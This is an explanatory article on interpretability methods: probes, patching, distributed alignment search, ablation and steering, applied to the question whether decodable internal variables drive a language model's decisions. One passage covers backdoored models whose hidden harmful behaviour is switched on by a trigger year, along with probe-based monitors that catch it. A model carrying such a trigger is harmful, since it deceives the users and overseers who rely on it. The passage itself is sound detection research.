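# Do decodable variables in a transformer's middle layers control its decisions or only summarise them?

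## What probes read and what it means for a variable to control a decision

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property from the internal activity of a larger neural network. Researchers have trained probes on transformers, the networks behind language models, to predict a word's syntactic category, the truth of a statement or an attempt to deceive. When such a prediction succeeds, the network's internal state carries information about the property. Researchers who study the internals of language models disagree about whether the network uses that information.

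Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers, 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly and declined 147, typically with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei recorded the model's internal state at the end of each question, before the first word of the reply, and trained a probe to predict from that state whether the model would decline or answer wrongly. The probe was right in 89.4% of the cases it had not trained on, compared with 73.2% for guessing "wrong answer" every time and 82.0% for a classifier that saw only the wording of the question. The probe was most accurate at the last layer, but from layer 16 onwards its accuracy stayed within one standard deviation of that peak, so the outcome was already fairly readable a little past the middle of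 the network.

So something in the state, beyond the wording of the question, correlates with the outcome. The strength of this relationship is less certain, because Qwen3-1.7B itself had sorted the replies into correct, wrong and refused. When Kazei used a stricter grader's labels instead, the probe's lead over the wording fell from 7.7 to 3.9 percentage points. Even the larger lead would not show that the model relies on what the probe found, which Kazei calls "a separate question".

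### The state inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position (2,048 numbers in Qwen3-1.7B). The vector starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer then adds two things to it, the output of an attention module and the output of a small feed-forward network, or MLP. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, with normalisation steps left out:

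h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

The running vector h is the residual stream. Researchers often treat it as a shared channel that every component reads from and adds to, a view that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, what an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A probe may therefore pick up what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, which served some earlier step or no step at all.

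The MLP processes each position separately, and only attention carries information between positions. At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that position and all earlier ones. It converts the matches into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted sum of those positions' value vectors to the stream. Because positions in the models discussed here cannot attend to later ones, the last token of a question is the only one in it that can receive information from the whole question, which is why Kazei put the probe there.

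After the final layer L, the model converts the state at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token t in its vocabulary:

zₜ = uₜ · h_L + bₜ

Here uₜ is a fixed vector for that token and bₜ is a constant, often zero. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the model picks the next token from them. The decision to answer or abstain can therefore be expressed as a number computed from these scores. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an expression of ignorance. In 97.6% of cases across ten models, the sign of the difference matched what the model went on to do.

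At the last layer, researchers can calculate directly how a change in the state would change the scores, but they cannot do this at a middle layer. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a vector added at one layer alters the outputs of all later layers through non-linear functions, so its eventual effect is not a simple sum. To find out what a middle-layer state does, researchers have to change it and run the rest of the network.

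### How researchers train and score a probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It takes the state h at one layer and one position and returns a probability that the property is present:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over labelled examples, where y is 1 if the property is present and 0 otherwise. The language model's own weights do not change. The vector w is a direction in the space of states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. Much of the later argument concerns the effects of moving a state along w.

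With 2,048 numbers per state and only a few hundred examples, a logistic regression can fit almost any labels by chance. Kazei therefore compressed each state to its 16 main directions of variation first, and tested each probe on the fifth of the data that was held out from training. Hewitt and Liang proposed another safeguard, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the original probe. If the difference is small, the original probe's accuracy is little evidence about the network.

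Accuracy also misleads when one outcome is rare. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that must choose between stepping in and staying silent. Stepping in was called for in about 13% of the test cases, so a probe that always predicted silence would be right 87% of the time. The study instead relied mainly on the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Kazei's probe reached 0.944. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also reports high values, from 0.840 to 0.948, for probes that predict from the first token of a model's written reasoning whether the model will end by refusing a request.

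An AUROC measures ranking and does not depend on the cutoff between yes and no, so a score can have a high AUROC and still lead to many wrong decisions. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the difference between answering and abstaining scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, yet it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The states carried a fair amount of information about which questions had no answer, but the models still answered some of them.

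The name "probe" and the linear version come from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, though language researchers had begun to train similar classifiers at about the same time. Alain and Bengio worked on image recognition and compared their probes to thermometers, placed at many points in the network without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the error of the probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They saw that this looked paradoxical, since no layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it. Their explanation was that depth changes the form of the information and makes it easier for a linear classifier to extract. (In a transformer a single position can also gain information, because attention brings it in from elsewhere.)

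In the same work, Alain and Bengio also attached probes to a digit-recognition network before training it, when its weights were still random. The random layers alone lowered the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The digit was therefore easy to read from the middle of a network that could not yet recognise anything. Evidently, a variable can be linearly readable even when the network does not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review written after several years of such work on language, treats the method's limitations as a main theme.

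### Two roles for a readable variable

Suppose that a probe reads a variable from some layer, and that the model then makes a decision. At least three causal arrangements would let the probe predict the decision equally well. In the simplest, the variable lies on the route from the input to the decision:

input → variable → decision

A control variable is an encoded variable whose value the network itself uses, at or after the given layer, to make the given decision. Changing only that value would change the decision accordingly.

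The variable may also be a side branch of a common cause:

variable ← input → decision

This could easily happen with Kazei's questions. All 147 refusals came on questions about events after the model's training cutoff, and nearly every such question named a year. A recent year might trigger the refusal by one route and leave a trace of recency in the state by another. The trace would then predict refusals well without helping to produce them. To check for this, Kazei compared refusals only with wrong answers to other post-cutoff questions, and the probe still reached 87.0%, against 77.4% for predictions based on the wording. This rules out the cutoff as the whole explanation, but not every other common cause.

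Finally, the decision may come first:

input → decision → variable

Once a model has begun a refusal with "As of my knowledge cutoff", attention can carry that information to every later position. A probe at one of those positions would detect the refusal almost perfectly, but the signal it read would have had no influence on the model's choice of opening. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "pre-decisional" confidence and "post-decisional" confidence, which already reflects the model's policy on abstaining.

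A post-hoc summary is a decodable variable that the given decision does not depend on. It may be a side branch, a record of a choice already made, or a copy that nothing downstream uses. Probe accuracy cannot distinguish it from a variable that controls the decision. The same ambiguity arises when a probe does better than the model's own answers, as *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) found for a point of syntax. The model may have the information but fail to use it, or the probe may have found a pattern that only correlates with the property it was trained to detect, while the model's output depends on something else.

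Whether a variable controls a decision or only summarises it depends on the decision, the layer and the position. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), which describes decodability as "a property of a reader", reports an experiment on a model that was reasoning in writing about several candidate answers. The experimenters replaced the model's layer-20 state just before it mentioned one candidate with the state from just before it mentioned another. This often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no replacement. The state therefore influenced the next mention but had almost no influence on the final answer, at least when the experimenters altered it at a single layer and position.

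Kazei found a similar split between the opening of a reply and its substance. Pushing the last-layer state along a probe's direction made 97% of 30 previously wrong replies open with refusal wording, but only 30% were refusals; the rest went on to answer. The direction is also hard to classify as either a summary or a control. When Kazei converted it into token scores, the ten highest all belonged to forms of the word "as", so it seems to record an opening that earlier layers had already chosen. Yet the last-layer state feeds directly into the token scores, and changing it changes the word.

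Layer and position matter for more mechanical reasons. A variable may affect the decision at layer 12 and remain at layer 25 only as a copy that no component reads any more. At the final layer, a probe may still read the state at an earlier position in the question, but that state cannot affect the reply because no attention module remains to carry it forward.

### Why the difference matters in practice

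A post-hoc summary may be good enough for an alarm. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and others on models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on, such as a particular year in the prompt. A linear probe picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, and for that purpose it made no difference whether the model used what the probe read. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for this kind of monitoring, which runs probes on a model while it serves users and can abort a request. But a side branch's link to the behaviour may hold only for inputs like those in the training set, so an alarm built on it could fail silently on new kinds of input.

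To change a model's behaviour through a variable, the model has to act on that variable, and changing it has to leave the rest of the model's judgement intact. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), steering strongly along a direction associated with unanswerable questions raised abstention to 96.8% on those questions, but also to 95.2% on questions that did have an answer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) found the same problem. Steering replaced confident errors with abstentions only at strengths where it also began to replace correct answers. A direction can therefore have a strong effect on behaviour and still be a poor way to control the cases it distinguishes separately.

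Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers can then test by intervening: replacing a state with one from another run (patching), removing part of it (ablation) or adding a direction to it (steering). Some researchers hold that if a probe can read a variable before a decision, the variable usually helps to control that decision. Kumaran and colleagues argue this for confidence. Others hold that many readable variables are by-products of processing or records of choices already made. A more sceptical view is that even a successful intervention does not settle whether a variable normally controls a decision, because the artificial state may activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate.

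## How interventions at successive layers tell the two roles apart

If changing a value inside a network changes the decision, the decision can depend on that value at that layer. A variable's role can differ between layers, so researchers repeat the intervention at each one. The pattern of effects across layers, or profile, is different for control variables, side branches and records. These differences are easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand.

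### A network of four numbers

The inputs fall into two classes, c = +1 and c = −1. The state holds four numbers, a, b, z and r, which all start at zero. As in a residual stream, each layer adds its own results and leaves the rest alone:

- Layer 1 writes a = c and b = c.
- Layer 2 writes z = 2a.
- Layer 3 writes r = sign(z).

The network's answer is the sign of the final z. For class +1 the final state (a, b, z, r) is (1, 1, 2, 1), and for class −1 it is (−1, −1, −2, −1), so each number perfectly predicts both the class and the answer. But only a and z help determine the answer. No later layer uses b, and r records the answer that z has already determined.

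The base run uses an input of class −1, and the source run uses an input of class +1. Switching the whole input moves z from −2 to +2, a total effect of 4. The table shows the change in the final z when an experimenter copies one number, or the whole state, from the source run into the base run.

| Copied from the source run | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0 | 0 |
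| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z | not yet written | 4 | 4 |
| r | not yet written | not yet written | 0 |
| Whole state | 4 | 4 | 4 |

After layer 1, a controls the answer. Once layer 2 has computed z, copying a no longer has any effect, although a probe would still read the class from it without error. A variable stops affecting the answer once the last layer that uses it has read it, so only the intervention after layer 1 shows that a had an effect.

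The rows for b and r are all zeros, so we can't tell a side branch from a record by the final answer, but we can by measuring b and r directly. Copying a after layer 1 changes r from −1 to +1, because r is computed from the decision, but leaves b at −1.

The last row is the least informative. The whole state always includes whichever number matters at that layer, so copying it works at every layer and doesn't show which variable is responsible.

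Language models are noisier and more redundant than this, so finding no effect in a real experiment is weaker evidence than a zero in the table. But the expected pattern across layers is the same. Intervening on a control variable should have an effect from the layer that writes it to the layer that reads it. Intervening on a side branch or a record should have no effect at any layer, even if a probe can read it well.

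### Replacing the whole state

Whole-state patching replaces the base run's state at one site with the source run's state at the same site:

h_new = h_source

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the wider family of patching methods with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the model's internal states from one prompt, inserts one of those states while the model processes the other prompt, and checks whether the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. The choice of source prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate the model's representation of the language but not of the landmark.

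The usual measure is the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the total effect:

recovered effect = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the source run's result. In the toy network, z acts as the logit difference, and copying a after layer 1 recovers 4/4 = 1. Probabilities are less suitable because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can also mislead, since a patch that merely damages the model can lower the base answer's score and look like a success. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' scores separately.

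If the source run shows the behaviour and the base run does not, a patch tests sufficiency, and restoring the behaviour means the patched state was sufficient to do so. If the base run shows the behaviour, a patch tests necessity, and destroying the behaviour means the original state was necessary. The two tests can disagree. Suppose the behaviour depends on a component C that is active only if A and B are both active. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still off, but disrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough to activate C, restoring one works, while disrupting one has no effect.

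Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) call a full layer a "causal bottleneck" in their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. Replacing a layer's entire output gives the same result as changing the input, because everything that later layers receive passes through it. In a transformer, this holds only if the experimenter replaces the states at every token position. Patching only the last position at an early layer may do nothing, because attention has not yet brought the relevant information there. The effect of patching that position tends to grow with depth and is complete at the final layer. This pattern indicates at which layers the information arrived, but not which part of the state carried it.

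In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts, where it gave the correct word an average probability of 27.0%. They then obscured the subject's name by adding random noise to its token vectors, and restored one original state at a time. Restoring the final-layer state at the last token brought back the full probability, as the architecture guarantees. Restoring the best single state at the last token of the subject's name raised the average probability to 19.5%. This second result is more informative because the architecture did not guarantee it.

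The result also depends on how the experimenter alters the input. Zhang and Nanda examined a related finding from the same work, a peak around layer 16 when the experimenter restores the outputs of several neighbouring MLPs. The peak was two to five times as high when they added random noise to the subject as when they replaced it with another real subject. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend using real replacements instead.

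### Replacing one component

To test a variable and not a whole state, the experimenter replaces only the part of the state that lies along one direction v, scaled to length 1:

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

The product v·h is the state's position along v. The formula gives the base state the source's position along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. This intervention tests whether the source's component along v is sufficient to change the base run's decision. Exchanging the roles of the two runs tests whether that component is necessary to maintain the source run's decision.

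In the toy network the experimenter knows that a is a separate coordinate, but in a language model v often comes from a probe, which may blend several variables. After layer 1, a and b always agree, so a standard linear probe gives them equal weight, and its direction is (1, 1)/√2 in the coordinates (a, b). An interchange along this direction copies both numbers and moves z by 4, which would wrongly suggest that b matters too.

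After layer 2, the same kind of probe would point along (1, 1, 2)/√6 in the coordinates (a, b, z). The two runs differ by (2, 2, 4), which lies along that direction, so the interchange copies all three numbers and again moves z by 4. Repeating this experiment at every layer would produce the same flat profile as patching the whole state. The experimenter could avoid the mistake by finding inputs on which the candidate variables disagree, or by removing the z component from v. With that component removed, the interchange after layer 2 has no effect.

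### Learning the direction from the intervention

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, does not rely on a probe for the direction. It searches for the direction whose interchange has the effect that a hypothesis predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start from a simple algorithm that the network might implement, with named intermediate variables. The algorithm supplies the correct answer for any pair of base and source inputs after one of its variables has been swapped. The procedure then has four steps:

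1. Rotate the base and source states with the same matrix R.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
3. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust R to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's, keeping the network's own weights fixed.

When k is 1, this is the interchange formula above, with v as the first row of R. The remaining coordinates can hold activity that is irrelevant to the behaviour, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats as a separate subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates a variable takes up.

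To show why the rotation is needed, Geiger and colleagues use a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" from two inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold the input rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs yes if their sum exceeds 1.8. For the base input (0, 1) the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, and for the source input (1, 1) they hold 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing the base's x₁ with the source's should give (1, 1) and change the output to yes. But copying only the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays no, because x₁ is spread over both neurons. Undoing the rotation, swapping x₁ and rotating back gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the output becomes yes.

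Researchers score DAS by interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. They then swapped the values of two variables, "left pair equal" and "right pair equal", between inputs. Interchange accuracy was 1.00 at layer 1 but about 0.50, chance level, at layer 3. Searching over groups of individual neurons instead gave at most 0.60 at layer 1.

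The decline resembles the row for a in the toy network, and this network had presumably combined the two relations into an answer by layer 3. The parallel is incomplete because this network has no residual stream, so the relations may have disappeared instead of remaining as leftovers. The accuracies were also measured on the pairs used to train the rotation.

Even perfect interchange accuracy can leave it uncertain which variable a component encodes. In a second experiment, on the language model BERT, DAS found a component at layer 9 that behaved exactly like the relation "this word entails that word". Geiger and colleagues could split it almost perfectly into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word. The network was storing the two words, and the experimenters had combined them into a relation in their hypothesis.

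### Removing a component or adding to it

Ablation tests necessity without a particular source run. Along a direction v, with μ as the average of v·h over many inputs, the two common forms are:

zero ablation: h_new = h − (v·h)v

mean ablation: h_new = h − (v·h)v + μv

Mueller and colleagues prefer mean ablation to zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for a network and may lie outside the values that later layers normally receive. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library, also calls zero ablation out of distribution "by construction". A third form, resampling ablation, inserts the value from a randomly chosen input. In the toy network the average of a is 0, so mean ablation after layer 1 leaves z at 0 and the network without an answer, while the same ablation after layer 2 changes nothing.

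An interchange isolates one contrast, such as singular against plural, while an ablation removes everything a component carries. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it might lower the probability of "is" relative to "are" in sentences about a dog, but this would show little about how the model handles grammatical number in general.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, used ablation to check what probes had found. They trained a small transformer on two arithmetic tasks that shared one intermediate variable and each needed another of its own. A non-linear probe could read even the variable that the current task did not need, but a linear probe could not. For each variable, they then located the weights that computed it and disabled them. Removing the shared variable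 destroyed performance on both tasks. Removing a variable that only one task needed destroyed performance on that task but left some performance on the other intact. The other task served as a control, because general damage to the network would have hurt both.

Other methods erase a variable from the state instead of disabling weights. Amnesic probing removes the information a linear probe could use, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. In the two-task experiment, it did not reveal the separation that Lepori and colleagues found by ablating weights.

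Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the state:

h_new = h + αv

Steering tests whether a push along v is sufficient to change the behaviour. In the toy network, adding α to a after layer 1 moves z by 2α, so any α above 1 turns a negative answer into a positive one. The same push along b does nothing. Unlike an interchange, steering can give the variable a value that no real input produces. With α = 10, the base value of a would go from −1 to 9, though every input gives either −1 or 1. If such a large push changes the answer, it shows what the later layers do with an extreme value, and the effect may depend on a dormant pathway.

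The dose α also has no common scale, so Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, had to tune it separately for each method and model. They compared methods by how far each intervention moved the state, relative to the state's size. They also scored the coherence of the resulting text, which interventions often reduced. Without a coherence score, an experimenter could mistake general disruption for control over one variable.

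### Blocking a route

Patching and ablation change what a state contains, while attention knockout blocks connections between positions. The experimenter sets the attention weight from one token to another to zero in every head of the chosen layers, then checks whether the decision changes. This tests whether the connection is necessary for the decision.

Suppose the toy network is spread over two tokens, with a at the first and z at the second. Attention would have to carry a to the second token in layer 2. Blocking the connection in that layer would leave z at 0, while blocking it in layer 3 would make no difference. The transfer ends at the last layer where blocking has an effect.

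Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced this method of blocking attention in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They blocked attention across a range of layers at a time, because information blocked at one layer may already have crossed at an earlier one. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual recall in several languages, blocked about a fifth of the model's layers at a time. In that study, blocking attention from the last token to the subject and relation tokens hurt performance most in layers 10 to 20. This places the transfer in the middle of the network, but it does not show which features of the subject crossed over, since the blocked connection would have carried them all.

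Path patching is a finer method that tests routes between components. Patching a component normally affects everything after it, but path patching sends the altered value to only one chosen later component and gives all others the original. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot. In one, component A influences the output C only through component B. In the other, A influences C directly, while B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the result.

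Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to whole layers. They subtract Δₛ, layer s's contribution to the residual stream, from the input of one later layer and leave the stream otherwise intact. A strong disturbance means the later layer depends on what layer s wrote. In the toy network, subtracting layer 1's contribution would change what layer 2 computes but not layer 3's result, because layer 3 reads only z.

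### Total, indirect and direct effects

These experiments share a logic that statisticians developed for medicine. A drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator. Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001 defined the part of a treatment's effect that passes through a mediator and the part that does not.

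For a network, let Y(x, m) be the output for input x when the experimenter holds the mediator at value m, and let M(x) be the value that it takes naturally. Changing the base input x to the source input x′ then has three effects:

total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

An interchange measures the indirect effect by keeping the input the same and giving only the mediator its source value. The opposite experiment measures the direct effect by changing the input while holding the mediator at its old value. In the toy network, a after layer 1 has an indirect effect of 4 and a direct effect of 0, so all of the input's influence passes through it. For b, the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect is 4.

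The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. If the output is 1 only when A and B are both on, and switching the input turns both on, the total effect is 1. The indirect effect through A is 0, because turning on A alone leaves the output at 0. The direct effect is also 0, because switching the input while holding A off leaves the output at 0. A small indirect effect therefore does not mean that the rest of the influence bypasses the mediator.

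In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues extended this analysis to transformers. After "The nurse said that", one GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They measured the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set only that neuron to its value under "man". Researchers can run the same sentence through a network with and without such a change, whereas medical researchers cannot give the same patient both treatments under identical conditions.

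Vig and colleagues also treated attention heads as mediators, using sentences with an ambiguous "she" or "he". In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. The strongest heads were in the middle layers, and the effect was not concentrated this way in a copy of the network with random weights.

Related methods have several names. Geiger and other researchers developed interchange interventions from 2020 onwards to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. Meng and colleagues called their noise-and-restore procedure causal tracing, and "activation patching" became the common name for replacing internal values in general. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues organise this literature by kind of mediator: whole layers, individual neurons and heads, or directions and subspaces that span multiple neurons. Whole layers are few and easy to search,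 but too coarse to show how a model represents a variable. To test a specific hypothesis about a variable, they recommend subspaces found by methods like DAS, but warn that such a method may learn a concept that was not in the model.

### Controls

An effect is hard to interpret without knowing what an irrelevant change of the same size would do. The simplest comparison is an interchange along a random direction, but this usually changes the state too little. In a state of 2,048 numbers, it typically moves the state by only about 2% of the distance between the two runs (1/√2048), so almost any chosen direction would have a larger effect. A fair control adds a random vector of the same length as the change the real interchange made.

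The source run needs controls too. Patching from a source with the same value of the variable but different wording should not change the decision. If it does, the patch is transferring other information or causing damage. Patching from a source on an unrelated topic tests for damage more broadly, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, recommends patches of unrelated states for this purpose. It also recommends checking that different methods agree, so that restoring a component brings the behaviour back, ablating it destroys the behaviour, and both results hold on new examples.

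The natural control for a knockout is to block other connections in the same layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how a model chooses among named and described options, defines ten kinds of connection, including those from an option's marker to its name, to its description and to the other options. It blocks them in windows of four layers. If blocking any of them did the same harm, the experiment would have located a fragile group of layers rather than a particular route. Zhang and colleagues likewise compared the attention heads their theory identified with randomly chosen heads. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing the heads they expected to combine information reduced accuracy most, removing random heads had a moderate effect, and removing the heads they expected only to preserve information did the least harm.

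Testing pushes of several strengths is more informative than testing one. If a direction carries the variable, a small push should have a small effect, and a push the other way should have the opposite effect. A decision that changes only under a very large push, or changes the same way whichever direction the push takes, suggests that the intervention is disrupting the model's computation.

DAS needs a further control because it searches for directions where interventions produce the predicted output. Geiger and colleagues applied it to networks with random weights that performed the equality task at chance. The search did not improve interchange accuracy in small networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, so the search could steer a network that had not learned the task.

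Choosing the best layer after seeing the results creates a similar bias. If 28 layers all had a true effect of zero and their measurement errors were independent, the largest measured effect would still average about two standard errors above zero. The experimenter should therefore choose the layer, position, direction and dose using one set of inputs and report the effect measured on another.

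## The view that readable variables usually control what follows

Some researchers expect most interventions of this kind to succeed, and their reason begins with training. A language model learns by adjusting its weights to lower its prediction error, E. For the weights θ of a middle layer that writes to the state h, the adjustment depends on

∂E/∂θ = (∂E/∂h)(∂h/∂θ)

The first factor on the right is how much the error changes when the state h changes slightly. If no later layer uses a component of h, this factor is zero for that component, and training does nothing to preserve it. So if a trained model computes a variable accurately and writes it in a form that a linear probe can read, later layers probably use it.

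But "use" here means use somewhere in the training data, and a particular decision may ignore the variable. The same weights process every input, so a layer may compute whether each subject is singular or plural even though only some sentences need it. A useful variable can also produce other readable signals that the model doesn't use.

### Concepts as directions

Much of the supporting evidence relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of internal states. In 2013 Mikolov and others found approximate arithmetic relationships between the word vectors of an early language model. For example, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit a 2022 work by Elhage and others with making the term popular.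 They also note that the early regularities were inconsistent, with one set of word vectors solving 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

If a concept has a direction, that direction might be used both to read the concept and to change it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this "a direct handle" on what a model generates. Several of the results that Lee and colleagues collect fit this idea. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it shifted the model's text towards the bridge. Other researchers tested traits including truthfulness, sycophancy and pessimism in a 28-layer model, and found that both probing and steering worked best at layer 15. There would be no reason for the two to peak at the same layer if the readable variables only summarised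 the model's decisions.

Park and others tried to formalise the connection mathematically in 2024. They used pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and distinguished three claims: that the differences between the pairs share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. They showed that the "causal inner product", a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors, unites all three. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, credits this result with giving such directions "a clear causal interpretation". Lee and colleagues are more cautious, because the proof applies only to the last layer, where a fixed linear map turns the state into token scores. Experimenters usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

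The hypothesis also fails for some features. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and they represent the relation between a country and its capital linearly but not the one between a company and its chief executive. Few people now defend the strong version, that every feature is a direction. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Lee and colleagues also distinguish features that can be read from features that the model uses, and they want each claim about either kind to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

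Even where a direction works for both purposes, the best direction for reading may not be the best for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested a whole range of directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At one end was the difference between the average states of the two classes, Δμ, which is a common choice for steering. At the other was a probe that also took account of Σ, the spread of states within each class:

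w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A large λ gives the mean difference and a small one gives the probe. Suppose two classes differ by 2 units on a coordinate with a variance of 4, and by 1 unit on another with a variance of 0.1. With λ at zero, the probe's weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.1 = 10, so it relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, although the classes differ more on the first. A low-variance coordinate can separate the classes well even if the model does not necessarily use it.

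The experiments also showed that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how far its direction moves behaviour. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean differences had only 0.60 to 0.89. But when the experimenters matched the pushes by their side effects on unrelated text, the best truthfulness probe moved the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. Probe directions do tend to move behaviour, as the view predicts.

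### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known early case is Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained to continue lists of Othello moves in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model received only the names of squares, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games could not explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

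Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error of at least 20.4%, not far below the 27% to 29% they reached on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer did much better, with an error that fell to 1.7% after layer 7 but stayed near 26% on the untrained network.

To find out whether the model used this board, the experimenters edited it. They chose one square, say a white disc to turn black, and shifted the state x in small steps until the probe reported the new board B′:

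x′ = x − α · ∂Loss(probe(x), B′)/∂x

One edit was not enough, because attention at the next layer brought in information about the old board from earlier moves and partly undid the change. The researchers therefore repeated the edit after each subsequent layer, through the last. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, including some that were illegal in the real position.

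This was strong evidence that the board state controls the predicted moves, but it had two weaknesses. The edits continued through the last layer, so the experiment did not show where the model uses the board state. And *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a non-linear probe is powerful enough that it might have computed the board state from simpler information about the moves.

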